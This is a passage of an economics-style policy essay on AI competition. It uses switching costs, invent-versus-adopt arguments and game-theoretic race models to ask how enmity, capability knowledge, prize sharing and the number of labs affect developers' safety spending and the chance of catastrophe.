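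Testing standards offer more room for advantage. A company that helps write them can propose the tests it already runs, so that only its rivals have to change their procedures. It can also leave out tests on which its models do badly. Fixed costs favour large companies too. A $20 million testing programme would take 20 percent of the revenue of a firm that earns $100 million a year, but less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's. The tests can still be useful, but this is a good reason not to let the largest developers write them alone.

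*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) connects the two kinds of standards. In its model, a vendor does just enough visible safety work to satisfy buyers, then decides how much to spend on actually reducing harm. Customers can monitor the product, but evidence of a problem is worth less to them when it is harder to switch vendors, because the part of their losses they can recover is divided by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost.

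In the worked example, cutting the switching cost s from 9 to 1 lowers the probability of harm from 37 to 27 percent, because customers monitor more and the vendor responds. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. These numbers are illustrative and depend on the assumption that the customer suffers the harm. A customer has much less reason to monitor an AI model that might help a stranger build a weapon. Easy switching can therefore support safety testing but not replace it.

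The White House claims that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, which Homeland Security News Wire disputes. Wide use can turn a protocol into a standard because everyone wants to connect to what others already use. But a testing standard needs a regulator or a large buyer to require it, and the European Union can require one without having the best models.

### Do most users need the best model?

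Furman thinks fewer and fewer customers will need the most capable models. He compares frontier developers to carmakers that raise their top speed from 300 to 400 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers but not to commuters, who can manage with 100. Developers would be competing for a shrinking group of customers, mainly in cybersecurity and cutting-edge research, while everyone else bought whatever was cheap and good enough.

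Prices and traffic partly support his view. The price of AI text processing has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, open-weight models now handle most of the traffic by volume.

But the car comparison leaves out that people ask more of models as they improve. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step task without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. So a difference too small to notice in a single answer can determine whether a company can hand over the whole job. Zhang and Zhang add that when prices fall, companies tend to build more complicated agents, so lower prices may increase demand for better models.

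Spending supports this reply. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter came from models less than six months old. Some of those customers may have just accepted an upgrade, so this doesn't prove that they needed the newest model. Still, Furman seems right about how many requests need the best model but, so far, wrong about which models customers spend their money on.

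### Is it better to invent AI or to adopt it?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. The United States had trained many ordinary engineers who could put the new methods to work. Japan later led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States gained more from computers.

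If AI follows this pattern, a country that reaches the frontier six months late but adopts AI faster could come out ahead. Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, cited in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, argue that American companies are distracted by AGI while China concentrates on practical uses. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, geopoliticsagi separates the race to innovate from the race to integrate AI into the economy and considers America's position in the second far more precarious.

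A critic of Ding can reply that AI may spread in a way that electricity couldn't. Rebuilding factories around electric motors took decades, and the motors couldn't design better motors or retrain workers. Capable AI agents could do much of their own installation, and the leader could keep its best model to itself. Hacking and espionage also don't need wide adoption, since one agency with the best system may be enough.

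The reply is strong for cyberweapons. For the wider economy, it depends on the leader getting and keeping a large speed-up from automated research, which hasn't happened yet. Until it does, Ding's history is the better guide to economic strength, and by that standard a few months of testing matter much less than how many hospitals and factories can use the resulting AI.

### What does a three-month delay cost?

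Anthropic admits in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors. The commercial cost of such a delay depends on whether customers can switch to a competitor and later switch back.

Suppose a developer releases its next model three months late, while a rival already has a better one. The table gives the developer's total loss over two years, in months of current revenue. The developer currently sells 100 units a month, and would normally gain new customers worth 5 units every month in a fast-growing market or 1 unit in a slow-growing one. If switching costs are low, existing customers worth 10 units leave in each month of the delay. After the release, they return in equal steps over three months, along with the new customers the developer missed. If switching costs are high, no existing customers leave, but new customers who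 chose the rival stay with it for the rest of the two years.

| | Fast-growing market | Slow-growing market |
|---|---|---|
| Low switching costs | 1.35 months | 0.99 months |
| High switching costs | 3.45 months | 0.69 months |

All these inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Low switching costs make the loss quick and mostly temporary. High switching costs help a developer keep its existing customers, but they also mean that new customers who choose a rival stay with it longer, so delay hurts the developer most when much of the market is still choosing a supplier. The loss would be far smaller if the rival needed more than three months to catch up, because customers would have nothing better to switch to. The loss would recur if testing delayed every model and rivals didn't test for as long.

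AI sales are growing fast, and switching costs appear fairly low for most business customers, which puts today's developers closest to the top left of the table. Anthropic's third quarter fits that reading. Its quarterly growth fell from 145 to 45 percent, which thezvi attributes partly to a temporary decline in the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's. Its revenue still rose, and he expects growth to pick up again. A developer in this position could lose billions of dollars by testing for three more months, but it would have a good chance of winning the customers back with its next model.

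## How does the size of the winner's prize affect safety?

A patent is a prize that only one firm can hold, and economists have studied races for patents since the early 1980s. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in 1983, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers a few years later, found that rivals spend most on research when they are close together, and that a firm far enough behind may give up because it has little chance of winning. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that in much of this work, the only harm from racing is the money that losers waste. A race to build a dangerous technology can also end in a disaster. A developer that can win back its customers after a late release has little reason to risk a disaster by rushing. Since 2013, several groups have modelled how much more risk a developer would take if coming second meant losing everything.

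### What the runner-up keeps

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.6 more than it would with full safety, but if it wins, it has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

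In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the winning team avoids disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and the losing teams each get 1 − e, where e is what the model calls enmity. In a disaster, every team gets 0. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, but when e = 1 a loser always gets nothing, so a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. The leader would like to be perfectly safe, but each bit of safety it adds makes it easier to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by going slightly below s − Δ, because it has to make up for its lower capability. It would then win and expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as

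s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader chooses the highest safety that keeps the second team from overtaking:

s = min(1, Δ ÷ e)

This matches the formula in the paper. The table applies it to a leader with an advantage of 0.2, which means the leader can be 0.2 safer than the second team and still tie with it.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Second team's expected payoff |
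|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

The leader has the same advantage in all three rows. Only the runner-up's share changes, and that alone moves the chance of disaster from 80 percent to zero. In the top row, the leader would indeed lose if it alone became more careful, but cutting safety also reduces the prize's expected value by four fifths.

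In the middle row, a rule requiring full safety could help both teams. The more capable team would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the second team's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. In the top row, the second team gets nothing with or without the rule. So a winner-take-all prize makes the race more dangerous and removes the second team's reason to agree to a rule.

### Is enmity always high in a winner-take-all market?

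Not necessarily, because e also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of winning at 1 and the value of a disaster at 0. With any other values W for winning, L for losing and D for a disaster, the equivalent formula is

e = (W − L) ÷ (W − D)

Suppose a developer values winning at 100, losing at 20 and a disaster at 0. Then e is 0.8, and a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.25. If the developer instead values a disaster at −300, because it could kill the company's own staff and their families, e falls to 0.2 and the leader chooses full safety. If the value of winning then rises to 500 while the other two values stay the same, e rises to 0.6 and the safety level falls to 0.33.

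A bigger prize therefore reduces safety when the extra value goes to the winner, but not when the loser gains in proportion or when everyone fears the disaster enough. A company that loses a winner-take-all market goes bankrupt, but its employees survive, so its e should be well below 1 for a catastrophic risk. It could still act as if e were close to 1 if it counted only its shareholders' losses, since bankruptcy costs them the same whether a rival or a disaster causes it.

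States can reach a high e more directly, because a government may consider losing almost as bad as a catastrophe if it expects a rival's victory to mean permanent subjugation. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give two reasons for high enmity: the states are already bitter rivals, or the technology would greatly change their relative power. Even bitter rivals have little reason to neglect safety when developing a new fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm. The paper also finds that a race gets safer when the states expect a disaster to hurt them more. But a state that fears disasters will still lower its own safety if its rival fears them less.

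Saying that "whoever wins AI wins" may therefore itself do some harm. In these models, developers respond to what they believe the loser will get. If they expect the loser to keep little of the market, they will cut safety accordingly, even if the loser would in fact keep a large share.

### Is it safer to know how strong a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's. They assume each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

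| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, but it would bear the added risk every time it won. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

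The other two cases are dangerous for different reasons. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, and a weak team usually wins only if its rivals are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, two very strong teams will both cut corners on safety if they are closely matched. As capability becomes more important, the chance that all the teams are weak falls quickly, while the chance of a close match falls more slowly. This is why public knowledge is safer in the last row of the table and more dangerous in the row above it.

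Today's developers are closest to the third case. They publish benchmark scores, and in September the top two companies were about three weeks apart on the best public measure. If the highest score decided a winner-take-all race, such a small gap would be close to the worst position in the model. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win, which is hard to believe of real research.

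Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their model of two states, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the states' performances, k (capability minus safety, as before):

chance that state 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and m is decisiveness, which measures only how reliably better performance wins. Enmity still determines how much the loser keeps. If one state's performance is 0.2 higher, it has a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues, and the leader's safety is again min(1, Δ ÷ e), where e is enmity.

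Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because the same small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. In an example with enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. At that value, a state with a performance advantage of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes states safer, because states that find they are far apart compete less hard and states that are close together gain too little from reducing safety.

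Knowing how far a rival has got can slow a race or speed it up, as two Cold War cases illustrate. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate public knowledge might have prevented that build-up. In the space race, however, knowledge made the Americans hurry. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed them how close the race was, and they sped up a delayed satellite programme. One launch failed in December and another succeeded in January.

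The example given for decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly when they would have a bomb, and they were spending heavily and keeping their results secret. They tested it in 1945 although some of the physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, so enmity rose along with decisiveness. The missile example is about building too many weapons, which isn't quite the same as skipping safety checks. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they aren't a strong test of it.

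Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), applies this to AI. If known methods and more computing power are enough, the developer with the advantage will probably keep it, but if progress needs a new algorithm, a weaker rival might find it first. By that reasoning, publishing capability scores helps while the route to advanced AI is unclear, but could become harmful once it is clear.

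### When is the developer behind the more dangerous one?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public knowledge, a larger gap always makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues found that a larger gap can make the race more dangerous when developers can wait. In their model, two states each learn more about the technology over time. In every period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without any risk.

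Suppose one state is behind another, but not hopelessly. It could wait and learn, but the leader might win first. If losing would be terrible and its crude version of the technology has a fair chance of working, it deploys that version immediately. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is only somewhat behind may see a shortcut as the only way to win.

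The comparison between a gap and a tie depends mainly on one product:

enmity × chance that the crude version ends the race

When this product is high, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. When it is moderate, the second state waits until it has caught up, and a tie is more dangerous. When it is very low, neither state takes any risk. Stafford and colleagues proved this for certain ranges of the other quantities and found the same pattern in many numerical examples outside those ranges. The paper is a preliminary draft, though, and when several outcomes are possible, it reports the one with the least risk.

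This complicates the case for using export controls to give American developers more time to test. If Beijing regarded an American victory as a disaster, a somewhat larger gap might push Chinese developers to deploy systems they didn't understand, while a much larger one might persuade them to stop trying. Stafford and colleagues suggest looking first at ways to reduce enmity, and doing so never increases risk in their model. They don't recommend trying to manage the gap to reduce risk.

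They also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous overall. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20 percent, the leader also waits, and the two use only the safer version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk of an attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to take a risk they had been avoiding. Cutting it from 16 to 5 percent would be a clear gain, because both states were already deploying their most powerful versions.

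A partial safeguard can do harm if it leads an AI developer to release a model that the company would otherwise have kept back. This is a reason to test whether the safeguard works well enough before relying on it, but not a good reason to stop safety research, because the harm occurs only over a middle range of risk.

### Short races and long ones

A developer may also earn money along the way, which makes the final prize less important. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with such earnings, in which reaching AI supremacy takes W rounds of development. The fastest developer earns a benefit b in each round and a much larger prize B at the end. Developers who skip safety precautions work faster and spend less, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

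In the paper, the final prize (B) is worth 10,000 and the regular income (b) is 4 per round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so speed matters far more than regular income. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and developers care mostly about regular income. In the long race, most developers choose safety unless the risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught are both low.

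The short race has three zones. Let r be the chance that a developer who always skips precautions suffers a setback, and let v be its speed compared with a safe developer's. If everyone is unsafe, everyone arrives v times as fast but keeps the gains with probability 1 − r. The group does better by being safe if (1 − r)v is less than 1, or

r > 1 − 1 ÷ v

Individual developers need a higher risk before they choose safety. Two safe developers split the prize, so each gets half. A safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets nothing. An unsafe developer gets half against another unsafe one and the whole prize against a safe one, in each case multiplied by (1 − r)v. Adding up the two possible opponents, the safe strategy earns one half and the unsafe strategy earns three halves times (1 − r)v. Safety spreads only if

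r > 1 − 1 ÷ (3v)

For unsafe developers who work 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers choose safety without being told to. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all be better off if everyone were safe, but they drift towards being unsafe, so Han and colleagues think regulation helps in this range. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues think regulation does harm by slowing a race that is worth running fast. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later overview of this line of work, similarly warns that punishing all unsafe behaviour in a short race can lead to over-regulation.

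The lowest zone shouldn't reassure anyone about catastrophic risks, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn. They report that their results still hold when a setback hits every developer in the race, but this still leaves out harm to the public. A racing company may accept a 30 percent chance of losing its investment, but it would be absurd to take that risk with the lives of people who have no share in the company. Counting those people would lower the boundary at which regulation becomes worthwhile, perhaps close to zero.

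The result about the length of the race is more useful. AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models that nobody considers the end of the race, so they seem to be in a long one. But a company that expects a self-improving model in two years will act as though the race is short. Companies that expect a short race may need different regulation from those that expect a long one, even if they sell the same product today.

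### Sharing the prize in advance

If the gap between winning and losing makes developers cut corners, they could agree beforehand to narrow it. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one way to do this, the windfall clause, under which companies promise to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with fairness. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model to see whether it would also improve safety.

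Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d be how much companies dislike giving it away, on a scale where 0 is as good as keeping it and 1 is as bad as a disaster. The clause replaces e with a lower effective enmity:

effective enmity = e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)

It falls because the companies now compete for a smaller part of the prize, and the winner and losers value the donated part equally. The table again shows the leader with an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, assuming that d is 0.2.

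| Share pledged (τ) | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Second company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by promising to give away about two thirds of the prize, because it no longer has a 60 percent chance of destroying the whole prize. In this example, the leader would gain from a suitable clause as long as d were below about 0.71. Bova and colleagues found that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. A leader far enough ahead to take full safety precautions already would only lose money by signing, but in the model such a leader isn't the source of the danger.

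The clause has to bind every competitor, so Bova and colleagues suggest that it should take effect only once all of them have signed. Enforcing it would be harder because, as they acknowledge, a company with enormous profits from AI might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If its rivals expect that, the clause won't change their behaviour.

The clause also works only for a prize that people can divide, such as profits, and not for military superiority. It could therefore make OpenAI and Anthropic more careful when competing with each other but have little effect on the race between the United States and China.

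A market split among several companies lowers enmity in a similar way, without a contract. If the second company to release a model can still sell to a third of the market, L is higher and e is lower. In these models, the market described so far, with several large suppliers and customers who can switch back, is therefore safer than a winner-take-all market, as long as the companies expect it to stay that way.

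### What the models take for granted

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race has a single finish, after which nothing the losers do matters. Each team also chooses only once, so no team can reward or punish a rival for how careful it was. AI development hasn't had such a finish yet. If it never does, each release is a smaller contest in which the loser keeps most of what it had, so companies have less reason to gamble on any one release. But the risk recurs with every release, so a divided market could still be dangerous over a decade even if each release were safer. For example, a 1 percent chance of disaster per release becomes a chance of about 40 percent over 50 releases.

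The score of c − s means that every gain in safety lowers performance by the same amount. Some testing does slow a company down, but some finds faults that would have driven customers away, and a company would do that testing even in a fierce race. The formula applies only to the rest, which probably includes the tests that matter most for catastrophic risks, since customers have little reason to pay for protecting strangers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend directing research towards kinds of AI where teams gain the least by cutting corners. They also find that extra teams usually add to the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Gan returned to the question of how extra teams affect safety in 2026.

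In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's safety also affects the risk, as it would if both developers were running dangerous systems before either had won. The more the loser's safety affected the risk, the more dangerous the race became. Losers tend to be weaker developers who have taken fewer precautions, and each developer also benefits less from its own precautions when part of the risk comes from someone else. This version seems more realistic, since several companies already release models close to the frontier.

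In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers are also less careful because a disaster harms everyone equally. A second team that expects to suffer from the leader's recklessness anyway has less to lose by being reckless itself. If a disaster harmed only the team that caused it, the second team could count on 1 − e whatever happened to the leader, and it would overtake only if s − Δ were greater than 1 − e. With Δ at 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader could then choose a safety of 0.7, compared with 0.4 when the disaster is shared.

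## Is a race safer with fewer developers?

In most models, an AI race is safer with fewer developers, because a developer with fewer rivals has less reason to hurry. But in at least one, a race between two developers is more reckless than a race among ten. The models differ mainly in whether each extra developer adds its own chance of disaster. Even if a smaller field would be safer, merging the developers would leave somebody in control of the one remaining project, a drawback the models mostly omit.

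### More rivals, less safety from the same resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety delays the firm's AGI but lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe. When more firms split the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction of its portion on speed.

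As an invented example, suppose an industry has 100 units of resources to split between speed and safety. Two firms with 50 units each might put 60 percent into speed, which leaves 40 units for safety across the industry. Five firms with 20 units each might put 80 percent into speed, which leaves 20. With the same total resources, the industry with five firms would reach AGI sooner and do half as much safety work.

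A new firm that brings its own money and chips is a different case because it adds resources as well as a rival. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also use the extra resources for more safety work, but when there are many, the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments might do best to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. This is nearly the opposite of a policy that lets anyone compete but taxes everyone's compute.

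### Why would a firm race towards a likely loss?

With fewer than a critical number of firms, each spends enough on safety that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for it. When there are more firms than that, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway.

A small example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm values winning safely at 100, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −300. Suppose also that whoever builds AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that two racing firms are equally likely to win. The table gives the first firm's expected payoff.

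| | Rival races | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm races | −55 | −20 |
| Firm stays out | −90 | 0 |

If both firms stay out, both get 0, which is the best either can do. But if one firm races, the other faces the same 30 percent risk whether or not it joins, and joining at least gives it an even chance of the prize. UChicago Harris suggests this helps explain why some heads of AI companies publicly warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology.

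In this example, a worse catastrophe wouldn't change the firm's decision. If the catastrophe counted as −3,000 instead of −300, racing against a rival would give −865 and staying out would give −900, so racing would still be better by 35. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model of when rivals deploy AGI. In that model, the catastrophe appears in every rival's payoff and cancels out of the decision, so it deters nobody, however large it is.

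The cancellation requires the risk to be the same with or without the firm, which is a strong assumption. If staying out lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 30 to 20 percent, the firm would still race if a catastrophe meant a loss of 300 (−55 against −60), but would stay out if it meant a loss of 3,000 (−865 against −600). So a firm's excuse that the others will build it anyway depends on its belief that its own work adds no risk. A leading developer whose methods others copy would find that belief hard to defend.

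### How much safety must a month of delay buy?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the pressure to hurry. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest is used to serve customers.

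Each month during this period, a lab risks losing control of its AI. The monthly risks add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 0.12 means a probability of about 11 percent, and an H of 1.39 means 75 percent. Going more slowly gives safety research time to catch up, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer. In the model, the value of a month, V, is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

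The labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves the odds without guaranteeing a win. If Tₙ is the month in which lab n finishes the takeoff period, then

chance that lab n wins = e^(−κTₙ) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs)

This is a logit contest, the same form that Emery-Xu and colleagues used for two states, but with arrival dates in place of performance. The parameter κ sets how much a lead improves a lab's chance of winning. When κ is zero, the winner is random, regardless of speed. Gan sets κ to 0.075, which gives a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are tied.

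Suppose one of three level labs considers finishing a month earlier. It would receive its earnings a month sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent at the discount rate, r. Its chance of winning would also rise by 0.075 × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is a 5 percent increase on its original one-third chance. The prize makes up half of what the labs expect to earn (π = 0.5), so this raises the lab's expected earnings by 2.5 percent. The total gain is 2.75 percent.

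The lab has to weigh that gain against the added danger. If all three labs finished a month earlier, cumulative hazard would rise by V, so one lab acting alone adds only V ÷ 3. That extra danger threatens all three labs, but the lab considers only its own loss. The part that falls on others is the hazard externality. The lab stops speeding up when V ÷ 3 equals 2.75 percent, or when V is 8.25 percent. For any number of labs, N, the condition is

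V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With these values, Nr is 0.75 percent and the contest adds 7.5 percentage points, for a total of 8.25 percent. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the labs would stop at V = r, or 0.25 percent, because some lab wins the prize however fast they all go. A racing lab therefore needs a month of delay to add 33 times as much safety as the three labs would need under the shared rule.

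Suppose each of three labs could run a month of extra tests, which together would lower cumulative hazard by 0.03, or roughly three percentage points when the risk is small. Each lab's own tests would lower the hazard by 0.01 but lose the lab 0.0275, so each would skip them. If all three ran the tests, each would gain 0.03 and lose only 0.0025.

### Fewer labs or a smaller prize?

Gan then calculates how fast the labs would go in several situations.

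| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
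| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing one of the three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. Making the contest half as decisive lowers it by 26 points and keeps all three labs. So anything that lets latecomers win back customers could do about as much for safety as a merger. Either doubling the decisiveness or adding a fourth lab pushes research to its upper limit and raises the risk to 81 percent.

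But a contest can produce a dangerous race without being close to winner-take-all. A lab with a one-year lead still loses 45 percent of the time in the main scenario.

The common rule's research share of 0.06 percent is nearly a ban at the start, but it allows much more research later because compute in the model doubles every six months, however the labs use it. After 69 months the labs have about 2,900 times as much compute, and 0.06 percent of that is more than three times what a racing lab uses for research at the beginning. If a rule on research also reduced the labs' incentive to buy chips, the slow path would take even longer.

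### Where the numbers come from

The 75 percent risk is an assumption from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers it "for the sake of example", together with the 18 months, the three companies and a 40 percent risk under strict regulation. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research and picks the κ that makes them do so. The model therefore isn't evidence that three racing labs would face a 75 percent risk, but we can use it to estimate how that risk would change if the field or the contest changed, provided the other assumptions are about right.

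The same choice makes the contest look dominant. The contest accounts for 94 percent of the eight-point difference between a racing lab's hurdle and the common rule's, but only because Gan assigned it whatever effect was needed to reach the assumed speed.

The contest's share of the risk also depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the common rule's 6 percent. Removing the externality first, so that each lab fully counts the danger it creates, cuts the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest then contributes only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger acts as though every gain from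 speed were three times as large.

The contest matters less when the starting risk is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, Gan calculates that the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the contest accounts for 44 percent of the improvement on average. The method doesn't work for starting risks below about 12 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed. In the surveys he cites, AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk are 5 to 10 percent, though they would be higher if they assumed a full-speed takeoff. Gan's percentages are of little use to someone who puts the risk at 5 percent even with a full-speed takeoff.

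Requiring every lab to do more safety research helps much less if the labs are still racing. If all three had to put 25 percent of their compute into safety research instead of 5, racing labs would raise the share they put into other research from 50 to 75 percent, the most the rule allows. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, whereas the same amount of safety research under a common rule on speed would cut it to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on audits that six companies signed in September 2026, to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

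### Does each new developer add its own risk?

In the table above, Gan assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger if the pace of work stays the same, so three labs each cause a third of it and five each cause a fifth. This isolates the effect of competition, but it is an odd way to model a new entrant, since a fourth company training dangerous models would surely not make the other three less dangerous.

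He therefore also considers the case where each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The next table compares the two cases. The last two columns are approximate, calculated from his formula and interpolated between the values he reports.

| Labs | Research share, total danger fixed | Chance of catastrophe | Research share, danger fixed per lab | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 35% | 56% |
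| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 35% | 87% |

If each lab adds its own risk of catastrophe, labs race hardest when there are three of them and become more cautious as more join. A month's head start adds 1.9 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning against one equal rival but only 1.2 points against four, so labs with more rivals gain less by hurrying. A catastrophe would still destroy the business that each lab keeps even if it loses the race. Five labs are exactly as cautious as two, but their race is much more dangerous because they create two and a half times as much cumulative hazard.

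Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which came out a year before his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, found that extra rivals make a race safer. Each developer in his model decides how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the most reckless developer. A developer that is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all of them choose the same level of freedom, and the one that most wants to win determines how high that level can go.

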